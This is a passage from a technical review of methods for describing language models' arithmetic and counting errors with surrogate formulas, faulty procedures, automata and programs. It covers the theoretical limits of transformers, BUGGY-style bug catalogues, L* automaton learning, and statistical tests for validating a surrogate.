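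Results on lists of words suggest that tokenization, at least in its simplest form, does not explain counting errors. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists consisted of common words and others of random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models were more accurate on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. But these lists differ from 0010, where one token covers several items, so the Llama experiment would still be informative.

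### Whether theory forbids counting

Tan and colleagues suggest that the counting errors might be related to known limits of transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. They cite two theorems that translate transformers into formal logic. Ordinary first-order logic can state that some position in a string holds a 1, or that every position does. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of strings recognised by a transformer that stores each number with a fixed number of bits can be written in first-order logic with counting quantifiers, which refer to the number of positions where a statement holds. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. They showed that the properties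 these networks recognise can be written in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which state that something holds at more than half of the positions.

According to Tan and colleagues, such logics cannot in general count exactly over inputs of arbitrary length. For counting 1s, this is wrong. A counting quantifier does the job by definition, and majority votes can do it with a little padding. Take a string of four digits:

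- Append three 1s. Most of the seven digits are now 1s only if the original had at least one.
- Append one 1 instead, and most of the five digits are 1s only if the original had at least two.
- Append one 0, and the test becomes at least three.
- Append three 0s, and it becomes at least four.

The string passes as many tests as it has 1s. Majority logic can express the same tests for strings of any length, without actually padding them. Both theorems are also upper bounds on what transformers can do, but they can't rule out counting because the logic can express it.

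Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that with a fixed number of bits, an attention head (the component that collects information from other positions) can attend to only a bounded number of tokens. Such a network must eventually miscount as the string grows. This limit doesn't matter for strings of four digits, because a network can store the 16 answers as a table, and ordinary first-order logic can list the 16 strings one by one. Dave, Kifer and colleagues, in *Investigating Symbolic Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compare the space needed for such a table with that needed for a small machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and increments a counter. The table grows far faster with the length of the string, but at four digits either would fit easily into a model with a billion parameters.

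Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, study the problem in more practical terms. Attention computes averages instead of sums, so without information about position or length, a layer can't distinguish 01 from 0101. With that information, counting is simple provided the network uses at least as many numbers per token (the embedding dimension, $d$) as there are different tokens in the vocabulary ($m$). Each token can then have a direction of its own, and averaging over the string yields the share of each token. If $m$ is larger than $d$, the directions overlap and the shares contaminate one another. For this case they prove that some string of $N+1$ tokens produces an error of at least

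$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d} - 1},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, $L$ the number of layers and $R$ the maximum size of the embeddings, while $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how strongly each part of a layer can amplify its input.

This bound doesn't rule anything out for the Llama task either. Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an embedding dimension of 2,048, so $m^{1/d} - 1$ is about 0.006. Even if each of the four digits had its own token, $N$ would be 3, and the bound would exceed zero only if $(HK_1K_2)^L R$ were below about 0.009. A network with a value that small would hardly respond to its input. The task also uses only two symbols, which is the easy case in this theory.

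All of these results concern a single forward pass, but the wrapper let Llama write up to 250 tokens. Writing out steps greatly extends what a transformer can compute in principle, because it can record a running total and read it back, but it can still make mistakes. Yehudai and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to count step by step, and its error still grew with the length of the list. Sometimes it wrote a Python program and then made up the program's output. In another case it went through the list item by item but inserted a 2 that wasn't there, and got 7 instead of 6. Invented items could also explain Llama's overcounts, but without the text of its replies this is a guess.

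The most likely explanation for the errors on four digits is therefore that a small model had learned the task badly. Yehudai and colleagues also tested four models of two to four billion parameters on lists of 5 to 30 numbers, requiring an immediate answer. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B fell sharply as the lists grew. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini did much better, which the researchers attribute to training data richer in code, mathematics and logic. The four models have similar architectures, so architecture can't explain the difference.

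### How far current models can count

Larger and newer models have no trouble counting four items, but without tools they all eventually miscount as the number of items grows. Dai and Fan tested 205 models on strings such as "a, a, a", adding one item at a time. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Between the oldest and newest models, the median rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold.

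| Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 |

These figures are approximate, because repeat tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. Their explanation is that a note such as "40 so far" helps little when the items are identical, because nothing in the text marks where the fortieth item was.

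To count one symbol in a string of 0s and 1s, a model has to distinguish it from the other. When six open-weight models had to answer immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled reliably when all the items were the same. Accuracy at counting objects in images varies even more between models. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed about 80% accurate up to 150 dots, and Grok 4.20 only up to three.

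Larger models often make errors that have a simple form, which makes them better subjects for distillation than Llama's 16 strings. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors in one test, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. A formula equal to $n$ below a threshold and $n - 100$ above it would describe most of those errors. Ait Hou and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen 2.5 32B. In one comparison, it was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5% of lists of 11, where its most common wrong answer was 12. It tends to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones, as does Gemma 2 27B. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was too low 99% of the time, but the one-billion-parameter Llama overcounted, so the direction of the error varies within the Llama family. Ait Hou and colleagues and *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) both report that in many of these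 failures the correct count is still present inside the network.

SymTorch's default operators include neither a threshold nor a test for odd numbers. An investigator who plotted the model's answer against the true count would easily see either pattern and know which operator to add.

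## Programs, rules and automata in place of formulas

Thresholds and carries are awkward to write as formulas with SymTorch's default operators. Researchers have also used other kinds of surrogate: written procedures with a faulty step, rules for single digits, short computer programs, and automata, which read their input one symbol at a time.

### Correct procedures with a faulty step

The oldest of these methods was designed to diagnose schoolchildren's arithmetic mistakes. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) represented addition and subtraction as networks of small procedures, such as borrowing or finding the difference in one column. They gave each procedure an average of two or three faulty versions, called bugs. To diagnose a pupil, a computer worked through the same problems using different bugs, alone and in combination, and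 noted which reproduced the pupil's answers. It took about two seconds to try them all.

One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. Brown and colleagues give the example of 15300 − 9522, for which this bug produces 14222. The other rows of the table show the same rule applied to new problems.

| Problem | Correct answer | Answer with the bug | Error |
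|---|---|---|---|
| 867 − 543 | 324 | 324 | 0 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| 400 − 127 | 273 | 327 | 54 |
| 703 − 548 | 155 | 245 | 90 |
| 15300 − 9522 | 5778 | 14222 | 8444 |

The errors look unrelated, but they all follow from the one rule. Suppose the lower digit in column $i$ is larger than the upper digit by $d_i$. That column should contribute $-d_i \cdot 10^i$ to the answer, but the bug makes it contribute $+d_i \cdot 10^i$. The total error is therefore

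$$2\sum_i d_i \cdot 10^i,$$

summed over the columns where the lower digit is larger. For 703 − 548, this is 2 × (5 + 40) = 90. A search with SymTorch's default operators could find $x_0 - x_1$, but the remaining errors would look like scatter. The faulty procedure reproduces every answer without any fitted constants.

Even answers that look random can come from a consistent procedure. One pupil's teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was erratic, but whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry and left out the units digit. His columns for 2975 + 1828 added up to 13, 9, 17 and 3, so he answered 3191. He did the same in multiplication, where his answer for 68 × 46 was 24.

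Several bugs can produce the same answer, so the choice of problems matters. Brown and colleagues built a game called BUGGY, in which a computer played a pupil with a hidden bug and teachers set problems to identify it. One team saw the computer answer 13 to 17 + 5, and then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They concluded that the pupil added the two digits of any column total above 9, so that 12 became 3. This rule gives 13, 15 and 23 for the three problems, but so does adding up all the digits. On 21 + 39, the team's rule gives 51, but the computer answered 15, the sum of the digits. The team had missed this because their test problems were too similar to the first example.

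The same reasoning applies to Llama's answer of 1445 to 972 + 373. Another bug is never clearing the carry, so every later column adds it again. A pupil with this bug answers 1345 to 328 + 917, which is 100 too high. But the bug gives the correct answer to 972 + 373, so it can't explain Llama's mistake. Either adding the carry twice or a slip in 9 + 3 would explain it. An investigator could test the first explanation with one more query, because if Llama always added carries twice, it would answer 1255 to 328 + 917.

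A bug can be found only if someone has already thought of it. Brown and VanLehn report that BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY analysed the work of thousands of pupils and led to an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. But they described the catalogue as an ad hoc theory, and set out to predict which bugs would occur. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* proposes a simpler explanation, in which pupils leave out a rule or use one from another task. It accounts for about two thirds of the errors that ten-year-olds made in more than 1,500 problems, excluding misremembered number facts.

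### Faulty procedures in language models

Language models also make errors that a single faulty step could explain. According to *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025), when the correct answer to $a - b$ is negative, models often give the right number without the minus sign. Their accuracy is much higher if the sign is ignored, so $|a - b|$ describes many of their answers. SymTorch's default operators don't include the absolute value, so its search could not have returned this rule. A parser that skipped minus signs would produce the same pattern, so the parser is the first thing to check. The rule also describes only the models' output. Simple classifiers trained on their activations could predict almost perfectly whether the answer should be negative.

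Bie and colleagues used a catalogue of just two bugs for the long sums described earlier. To detect misalignment, they shifted one number by up to ten places and checked whether the resulting sum had the same first six digits as the model's answer. For example, shifting 555555 by one place and adding 123456 gives 5679006, so an answer beginning 567900 counts as misaligned. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time. The usual shift was one place for the Gemini and Gemma models and three for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which fits the link with tokens described earlier. Pupils also misalign numbers, and one of the subtraction bugs lines them up on the left, which turns 185 − 13 into 185 − 130.

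Bie and colleagues identified close carry errors by looking only at the first wrong digit from the left. For the sum 10 + 19, any answer from 30 to 39 counts as a close carry error, because the units add up to 9 and the tens digit is 1 too high. The category is therefore much looser than a bug in Brown and colleagues' sense, which predicts the whole answer.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed a procedure that could lead to such errors. Models write a sum from left to right, so they have to choose the hundreds digit before they have written the tens and units. In the proposed procedure, the model looks ahead by only one column:

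- If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, it assumes no carry.
- If they add up to 10 or more, it assumes a carry.
- If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the units, which it ignores, so it guesses.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the procedure correctly starts the answer with 4. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, and the procedure starts the answer with 3 or 4 with equal probability.

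Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token. They used five sets of 100 sums, each with a different carry pattern. Errors in the hundreds digit were concentrated in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, one with a carry from the units (as in 246 + 155) and one without (as in 256 + 142). This is good evidence because the procedure had predicted which sets would be difficult.

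The match with overall accuracy is less convincing. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the procedure should get 97.4% of first digits right, and the models got between 94.6% and 98.0%. However, they treated all 19 column totals, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add to 9, so the procedure should be right only 95% of the time. Three of the four accuracies were above 97%, which suggests that the models often did better than guessing on sums with a column total of 9.

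A procedure that fits addition may not fit other operations. Bolton and colleagues found that errors in multiplication do not follow the carry-based pattern reported for addition, although mistakes in the higher columns are more often off by one.

*MalruleLib* (2026), which builds on Brown and Burton's 1978 account of BUGGY, uses the idea in the opposite direction. It turns known misconceptions into executable procedures for evaluating how well language models understand pupils' thinking. One misconception is that 0.29 is larger than 0.3 because 29 is larger than 3. The library could also help diagnose a language model's own mistakes, as long as they resemble those of pupils.

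### Shortcuts for single digits

A model might instead learn a separate shortcut for each digit of the answer, without following any overall procedure. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, argue that this is what happens. Their basic unit, the subgroup, consists of some of the input digits and one output digit. Its quality measures how well those input digits alone determine the output digit. Let $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ be the two numbers with every other digit set to zero. For multiplication and output position $j$, the quality is

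$$Q = \Pr\bigl[\,\text{digit } j \text{ of } \tilde a\,\tilde b \;=\; \text{digit } j \text{ of } ab\,\bigr].$$

(The published formula compares whole masked numbers, but the worked examples compare single digits, as here.)

For 27 × 38, the last digits give 7 × 8 = 56, so the product must end in 6. This shortcut always works, so its quality is 1. The leading digits are a useful but imperfect guide to the first digit of the product. For 93 × 47, they give 90 × 40 = 3,600, which starts with 3, but the product is 4,371. The middle digits depend on several partial products and their carries, so no pair of input digits predicts them well.

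Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on between 6,480 and 64,800 multiplications and measured accuracy separately for each output digit. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10% on the longer problems, the rate expected from random guessing. The quality of the best two-digit shortcuts is also high at both ends and low in the middle.

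This shows that quality predicts which digits are hard to learn, but it is weaker evidence that the models use the shortcuts. Deng and colleagues calculated quality from the multiplication problems alone. A model that used ordinary long multiplication but made occasional slips would also do worst on the middle digits, where the most partial products are added. A more direct test, using only queries, would be to change only the digits that a shortcut ignores and see whether the model's output digit changes.

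Deng and colleagues also compared several altered versions of addition. Adding a constant of 1, 15 or 115 to every sum changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Keeping only the last digit of the sum raised accuracy by 26.1 points for Gemma and 13.7 for Llama. They relate this to the answer's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The entropy is 7.21 bits for the full sum of two two-digit numbers and 3.32 bits for the last digit. However, asking for only the last digit also shortens the answer and removes every carry, so the experiment can't show that lower entropy caused the improvement.

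Another experiment looked for signs of a longer procedure. The school method for calculating 12 × 34 adds partial products such as 12 × 30 and 12 × 4. Training on whole multiplications made the models better at partial products, but training on partial products made them slightly to considerably worse at whole multiplications. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models don't use partial products to multiply. This is plausible, but training a model on one type of question can also make it worse at another for unrelated reasons.

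Most of this evidence comes from training, which requires the ability to change a model's weights. It shows what two models learn easily from examples, whereas distillation describes a model as it is. An investigator can still use the idea of a subgroup to search for digit rules in a black box, by fitting each output digit to small sets of input digits.

### Programs with a memory

In a repeated game, a player's next move can depend on all earlier rounds. A program can model this dependence by storing a summary of past rounds and updating it after each one. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used such programs to describe how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors.

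The human data came from an earlier study, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against 15 bots. A full game lasted 300 rounds. Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten the opponent's previous one. The other eight looked for patterns in the opponent's play and exploited them. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B each play 20 games against every bot, which produced 90,000 choices per model. They queried the model separately for each choice, with the rules and the full history of the game in the prompt.

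They searched for programs with AlphaEvolve, a system that improves code by repeatedly modifying it. Like PySR, it keeps a collection of candidates and favours the better ones, but it uses a language model to propose changes instead of making them at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash received a program, some other candidates and their scores, and suggested edits. Each program takes the latest moves, the reward and its stored memory, and returns a probability for each possible next move and an updated memory. It has up to ten adjustable constants, which gradient descent fits to the data. The search started from a program that gives each move a probability of one third.

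AlphaEvolve pursued two goals. One was a high likelihood, which means giving high probabilities to the moves that the player actually made. The other was a low Halstead effort, an estimate of how hard a program is to write and understand:

$$E = \frac{\eta_1}{2} \cdot \frac{N_2}{\eta_2} \cdot (N_1 + N_2)\log_2(\eta_1 + \eta_2).$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. The expression $x_0 + x_1$ has an effort of about 2.4, and $x_0 + x_1 + x_0x_1$ has an effort of 28. PySR would assign them complexities of 3 and 7, so Halstead effort penalises the longer expression much more heavily.

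From the resulting Pareto front, Wang and colleagues chose the simplest program whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. They measured likelihood on games that AlphaEvolve had not used, which makes this rule safer than PySR's default of comparing losses on the rows used for the search. But they also reported the chosen programs' performance on the same games, so the published scores may be slightly too favourable.

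The researchers also trained a recurrent neural network on the same data to see whether the programs had missed any patterns. Like the programs, the network updates a memory after every round, but its memory is hard to interpret. The best programs predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the network did, and predicted the other three models better than it did. The network was small, with at most 16 hidden units per layer, so a larger one might have found more patterns. Much of the behaviour remained unpredictable. The chosen program for Gemini 2.5 Flash had a likelihood of 0.491, compared with 0.333 for random guessing. Some of this unpredictability was unavoidable because the models' replies were sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

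The chosen programs all keep a record of the opponent's moves, but the records differ in size.

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often each move occurs | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often each move occurs | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows each other move | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves | 27 |

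Suppose an opponent repeats rock, paper, scissors. Each move occurs a third of the time, so overall frequencies don't help predict the next one, but the nine-number table shows that paper always follows rock. If the opponent repeats rock, rock, paper, the nine-number table can't predict what follows a rock, but the 27-number table can, because paper always follows two rocks in a row. Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the models kept a more detailed record of the opponent.

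The sizes of these tables do not show conclusively what each player remembers. The programs for people, Gemini and GPT 5.1 also keep a 27-number table of how well each move has worked after different combinations of earlier moves, which offers another way to exploit a sequence. The program for people stores the opponent's three move frequencies as a running average, and a fitted constant affects how quickly old moves fade. If they fade completely after one round, the three numbers record only the opponent's last move.

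The difference between nine and 27 numbers also had little effect on prediction. After Wang and colleagues refitted the constants, the programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' choices almost as well as their own model's, with likelihoods at most 0.017 below the best. The difference between people and language models is better supported, since the program for people was significantly worse at predicting every language model, and the language models' programs were significantly worse at predicting people. However, the program for people describes an average over hundreds of players, some of whom may have used more sophisticated strategies.

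The search also had a strong starting bias. The prompt described Gemini 2.5 Flash as an expert in behavioural game theory and requested models of human behaviour. Most of the programs that fit well track the opponent and learn the value of each move. Both ideas are standard in that field, so their presence could partly reflect Gemini 2.5 Flash's training data.

Wang and colleagues call the programs "mechanistic hypotheses validated by predictive fit to data" and don't claim to have found the players' actual decision procedures. They propose looking for the same processes inside the models. The programs differ from the language models in at least one way, because a program carries its table from one round to the next, while a language model in this experiment received the whole history again with every query.

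### Learning an automaton from queries

An automaton is simpler than a general program. It has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Each time it reads a symbol, it moves to a state determined by that symbol and its current state, which is its only memory. In the basic version, each state is labelled "yes" or "no", and the answer is the label of the state reached after the last symbol.

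In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds the smallest automaton for an unknown yes-or-no rule by using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the rule's answer for one string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct for every possible string and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

L* treats two strings as leading to the same state if no ending has been found that makes their answers differ. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) traces this to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which a finite automaton exists for a rule exactly when the rule sorts strings into finitely many groups, where no ending distinguishes strings in the same group. L* keeps a table with a row for each starting string and a column for each ending (*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression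 on State Spaces*, 2019).

Suppose a language model has to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. If it always answers correctly, L* proceeds as follows:

1. It asks about the empty string, 0 and 1. The answers are no, no and yes.
2. The answer for 1 differs from the answer for the empty string, so 1 must lead to a new state. L* then asks about 10 and 11, and the answers are yes and no.
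3. So far, 10 behaves like 1, and both 0 and 11 behave like the empty string. L* proposes an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", in which a 0 changes nothing and a 1 switches the state.

The equivalence query confirms that this automaton is correct. Five membership queries and one equivalence query have determined the model's behaviour on strings of every length.

Now suppose the model answers "yes" to every string with three or more 1s. Its first five answers are the same as before, so L* proposes the same automaton. This time, the equivalence query returns a counterexample such as 1111, which has an even number of 1s but gets a "yes". L* adds rows and columns to its table until it can tell the states apart.

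| Start of string | No ending | Ending 1 | Ending 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 11 | no | yes | yes |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes |

The four different rows correspond to four states: no 1s so far, one, two, and three or more. The final automaton describes the model's error exactly, including the point where it stops tracking the count.

### The problem with equivalence queries

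A language model can answer membership queries as a black box, but nobody can answer an equivalence query about it, because nobody knows its answers to every string. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Moore that membership queries alone can't identify an automaton in finite time. However many strings an investigator has tried, a larger automaton could give the same answers to all of them and differ on a longer one. L* uses both kinds of query and runs in time polynomial in the size of the automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed with only one kind.

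A known limit on the number of states would solve the problem. If two automata with $m$ and $n$ states differ, they differ on some string of at most $m + n - 2$ symbols. Checking the two-state automaton above against a system with at most four states would therefore require only the 31 strings of up to four symbols, which include 1111. However, no useful limit is known for a language model.

*L*LM* (2024) points out that, in practice, researchers often replace equivalence queries with random tests. If 300 random strings reveal no difference, the true rate of disagreement is unlikely to exceed 1%, since the chance of missing a higher rate would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. But this applies only to strings drawn in the same way. In the faulty example above, random strings of ten symbols would reveal the mistake 46% of the time, while strings of up to three symbols never would.

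In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss and colleagues described a better substitute for L*'s equivalence queries when the target is a recurrent network. They grouped the network's internal states into a finite number of regions, which gave them a second, approximate automaton to compare with the one from L*. If the two disagree on a string, the network's output for that string shows whether L* needs a counterexample or the regions need refining. This makes the search for counterexamples systematic, but it requires access to the network's internal state, so it doesn't work on a black box.

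### Automata for language models

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies L* to transformers. A Moore machine is an automaton with an output attached to each state, so it can return a count or a digit instead of just yes or no.

Other methods learn probabilistic automata, which assign a probability to each possible next symbol in every state. Carrasco and Mayr (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, adapted an algorithm for learning such automata to language models whose output is restricted, for example to the most likely tokens. The restriction gives some symbols a probability of zero, which required a new definition of when two strings lead to the same state. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) instead uses queries for the probabilities of whole strings and recovers the probabilities of individual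 symbols from them. In tests on trained neural networks, even automata with relatively few states had low errors.

Unreliable answers are a particular problem for L* because it treats each table entry as a fact. A parsing error or a reply that changes between runs could create a state in the automaton that corresponds to nothing in the model. In *L\*LM*, a language model answers membership queries about a task described in words, and it may reply that it is unsure. The experiments with L* count "unsure" as "no", which puts answers in the table that the model never gave, as placeholder numbers do in the data for a formula search.

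Automata can also be built without querying the model. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts them in milliseconds from records of language models carrying out multi-step tasks. The automata can predict the next step or warn that a run is likely to fail. But the records cover only the situations that arose, so they can't show how the model would have responded to other inputs.

### Which language suits which behaviour

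The table compares formulas built from SymTorch's default operators with automata and programs. For arithmetic, the automaton is assumed to read one column of digits at a time, from right to left, and to write a digit after each column.

| Behaviour | Formula | Automaton | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct addition | 3 nodes | 2 states: carry or no carry | Short loop |
| Correct multiplication | 3 nodes | Impossible for numbers of unlimited length | Short loops |
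| Smaller digit from larger | No short exact formula | 1 state | Short loop |
| Odd or even number of 1s | One factor per digit | 2 states | Short loop |
| Number of 1s | One term per digit | One state per possible count | Loop with a counter |
| Count that drops by 100 above a limit | No short exact formula | Hundreds of states | Counter and one condition |

Digit shortcuts work for a narrower range of tasks. They use only a few input digits, which is enough to find the last digit of a sum or product exactly, but not to count the 1s in a string, because that count depends on every digit.

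Programs can express everything in the table briefly, but they are the hardest to search for. AlphaEvolve depends on a language model to suggest good candidates, and it can't guarantee that it has found the best one. L* has a guarantee, but only for behaviour that a finite automaton can describe, and only if something can answer its equivalence queries. Brown and colleagues' method needs the least computation because it only tries bugs from a list, but it can't find any bug that isn't on the list.

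An investigator can fit formulas, digit rules, bugs and programs to the same saved table of inputs and replies, without querying the model again. But L* has to query the model as it runs, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones.

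## How to test whether a surrogate describes the model

A surrogate can match every recorded answer and still describe the model badly. The counting formula reproduced all 25 of Llama's recorded answers, but it predicts a count of −1 for the string 0000. The table lists several tests that can expose such failures, in the order a careful study would run them.

| Test | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|
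| Known function through the same wrapper | A parser, operator set or selection rule that would have missed the right formula anyway |
| Held-out inputs | A formula that only memorises the fitted rows |
| New ranges and lengths | A match that holds only where the data lie |
| New seeds and samples | A formula that depends on the luck of the search or the draw |
| Removal of single points | A term that exists to fit one reply |
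| Search for disagreements | Large errors in places that random queries rarely reach |
| Comparison with simple baselines | A good score that a trivial description would also get |

### A known function in place of the model

Before querying the language model, an investigator can replace it with a short program that follows a known rule and writes its answers as text. The prompts, parser, number of rows, operators and criterion for choosing a formula stay the same. If the search doesn't recover the known rule from the program's answers, its failure to find that rule in a real model's answers isn't evidence that the model doesn't follow it.

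This check would probably have caught several problems in the Llama experiments. For example, testing a stand-in that converts temperatures correctly but words its replies like Llama would show that the parser can return 54 instead of 86.

For addition, the stand-in could give the right sum on 49 rows and an answer 600 too low on the other. The formula $x_0 + x_1$ would then have a loss of 7,200, while a formula with a pole near the wrong row could have a loss close to zero. PySR's default rule would reject the correct formula because of one wrong answer. A stand-in that adds without carrying would show that the search lacks a suitable operator.

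A pass covers only rules similar to the ones the investigator thought to plant.

### Held-out inputs and the 3/n bound

The next step is to query the model on new random inputs and compare its answers with the surrogate's. For whole-number answers, a natural definition of agreement is that the two match after rounding.

Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the model on a share $p$ of all inputs. The chance that $n$ independent random inputs reveal no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

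$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a surrogate agrees with the model on all $n$ held-out inputs, its error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Fifty inputs give a limit of 6%, 300 give 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. With one disagreement, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two, to about $6.3/n$.

The bound assumes that the investigator chose the formula before looking at the held-out answers. If the investigator instead tests all 20 formulas on a Pareto front and keeps one that passes, the probability that at least one bad formula passes by chance is at most 20 times the probability for one. The limit therefore becomes $\ln(20/0.05)/n$, or about $6/n$.

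The bound also applies only to the distribution the test inputs came from. If a test draws both numbers in a sum at random from 0 to 998, only one pair in 10,000 consists of two single-digit numbers. A surrogate could be wrong on every such pair and still pass a test with 300 inputs.

A surrogate can also have a low overall error rate but fail on every input the model gets wrong. If a model gets one sum in 1,000 wrong, $x_0 + x_1$ has a 74% chance of agreeing with it on all 300 of 300 random sums, even though it reproduces none of the model's mistakes. It therefore helps to apply the bound separately to inputs where the model was wrong. A surrogate that reproduces all 30 of 30 held-out mistakes misses fewer than about 10% of such mistakes, with the same confidence. For a model that gets 2% of sums wrong, collecting 30 mistakes takes about 1,500 queries.

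### New ranges and lengths

When two explanations predict the same observations, collecting more observations of that kind can't show which is correct. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object that circles a fixed centre at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1. This motion could come from an attraction that weakens with the square of the distance or from a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance, provided the two are equally strong at distance 1. Even an endless, perfectly accurate recording of the orbit can't show which law is at work.

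A new starting point can distinguish the two laws. If the object starts from rest at a distance of 2, the first law gives an initial acceleration of 1/4 and the second gives 2. After 0.4 time units, the predicted distances differ by 0.138. If the measurement error is 0.1 (one standard deviation), choosing a law from a single reading would be wrong about a quarter of the time, and choosing from an average of six readings would be wrong about 5% of the time.

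The equivalent test for arithmetic is to fit the surrogate on three-digit sums and test it on four-digit ones, or to fit it on strings of eight digits and test it on strings of twelve. If the surrogate fails, either it may have been wrong all along, or the model may behave differently in the new range, as Gemini 3.7 Flash does when its counts suddenly drop by 100. In both cases, the investigator learns where the description stops working.

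Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified model can match the original on familiar data but fail to match it elsewhere. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention layer compares vectors called keys and queries to determine which earlier positions to read. The researchers simplified the second layer by keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most.

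With as few as four dimensions, the compressed model made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings whose bracket structures had appeared in training. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the compressed model often differed from it. Another simplification made the layer read only the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original in every test except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

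The gap also appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. Models trained on Java agreed with their simplified versions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, so a new range of inputs doesn't always reduce agreement. The worst result came from simplifying a component that helps copy words from earlier in the text, which reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

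*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a follow-up, demonstrates one likely cause. The study reduced a small network's activations to two principal components. The network still identified an easy feature of the input perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until it had at least four components. Features that account for little of the variance can still matter, and a test on easy data won't show that they are missing.

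These experiments simplified the insides of networks, as Tan and colleagues did when they replaced MLPs in Qwen with formulas. Tan and colleagues measured the damage on Wikipedia text, so the damage could be quite different on code.

### New seeds, new samples and missing points

Rerunning the search on the same rows with a new random seed tests whether the formula depends on the seed. Rerunning it on newly drawn rows also tests whether the formula depends on the sample. The investigator should compare the formulas' predictions over a range of inputs, because two expressions that look different can describe the same function.

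Removing rows one at a time shows whether part of the formula depends on a single reply. In the addition data, deleting the reply that was 600 too low would cut the loss of $x_0 + x_1$ from 8,858 to about 1,700 and remove the main reason for a pole. Refitting only the constants after each deletion is quick, but repeating the whole search 50 times, at 5 to 15 minutes each, would take a laptop 4 to 13 hours.

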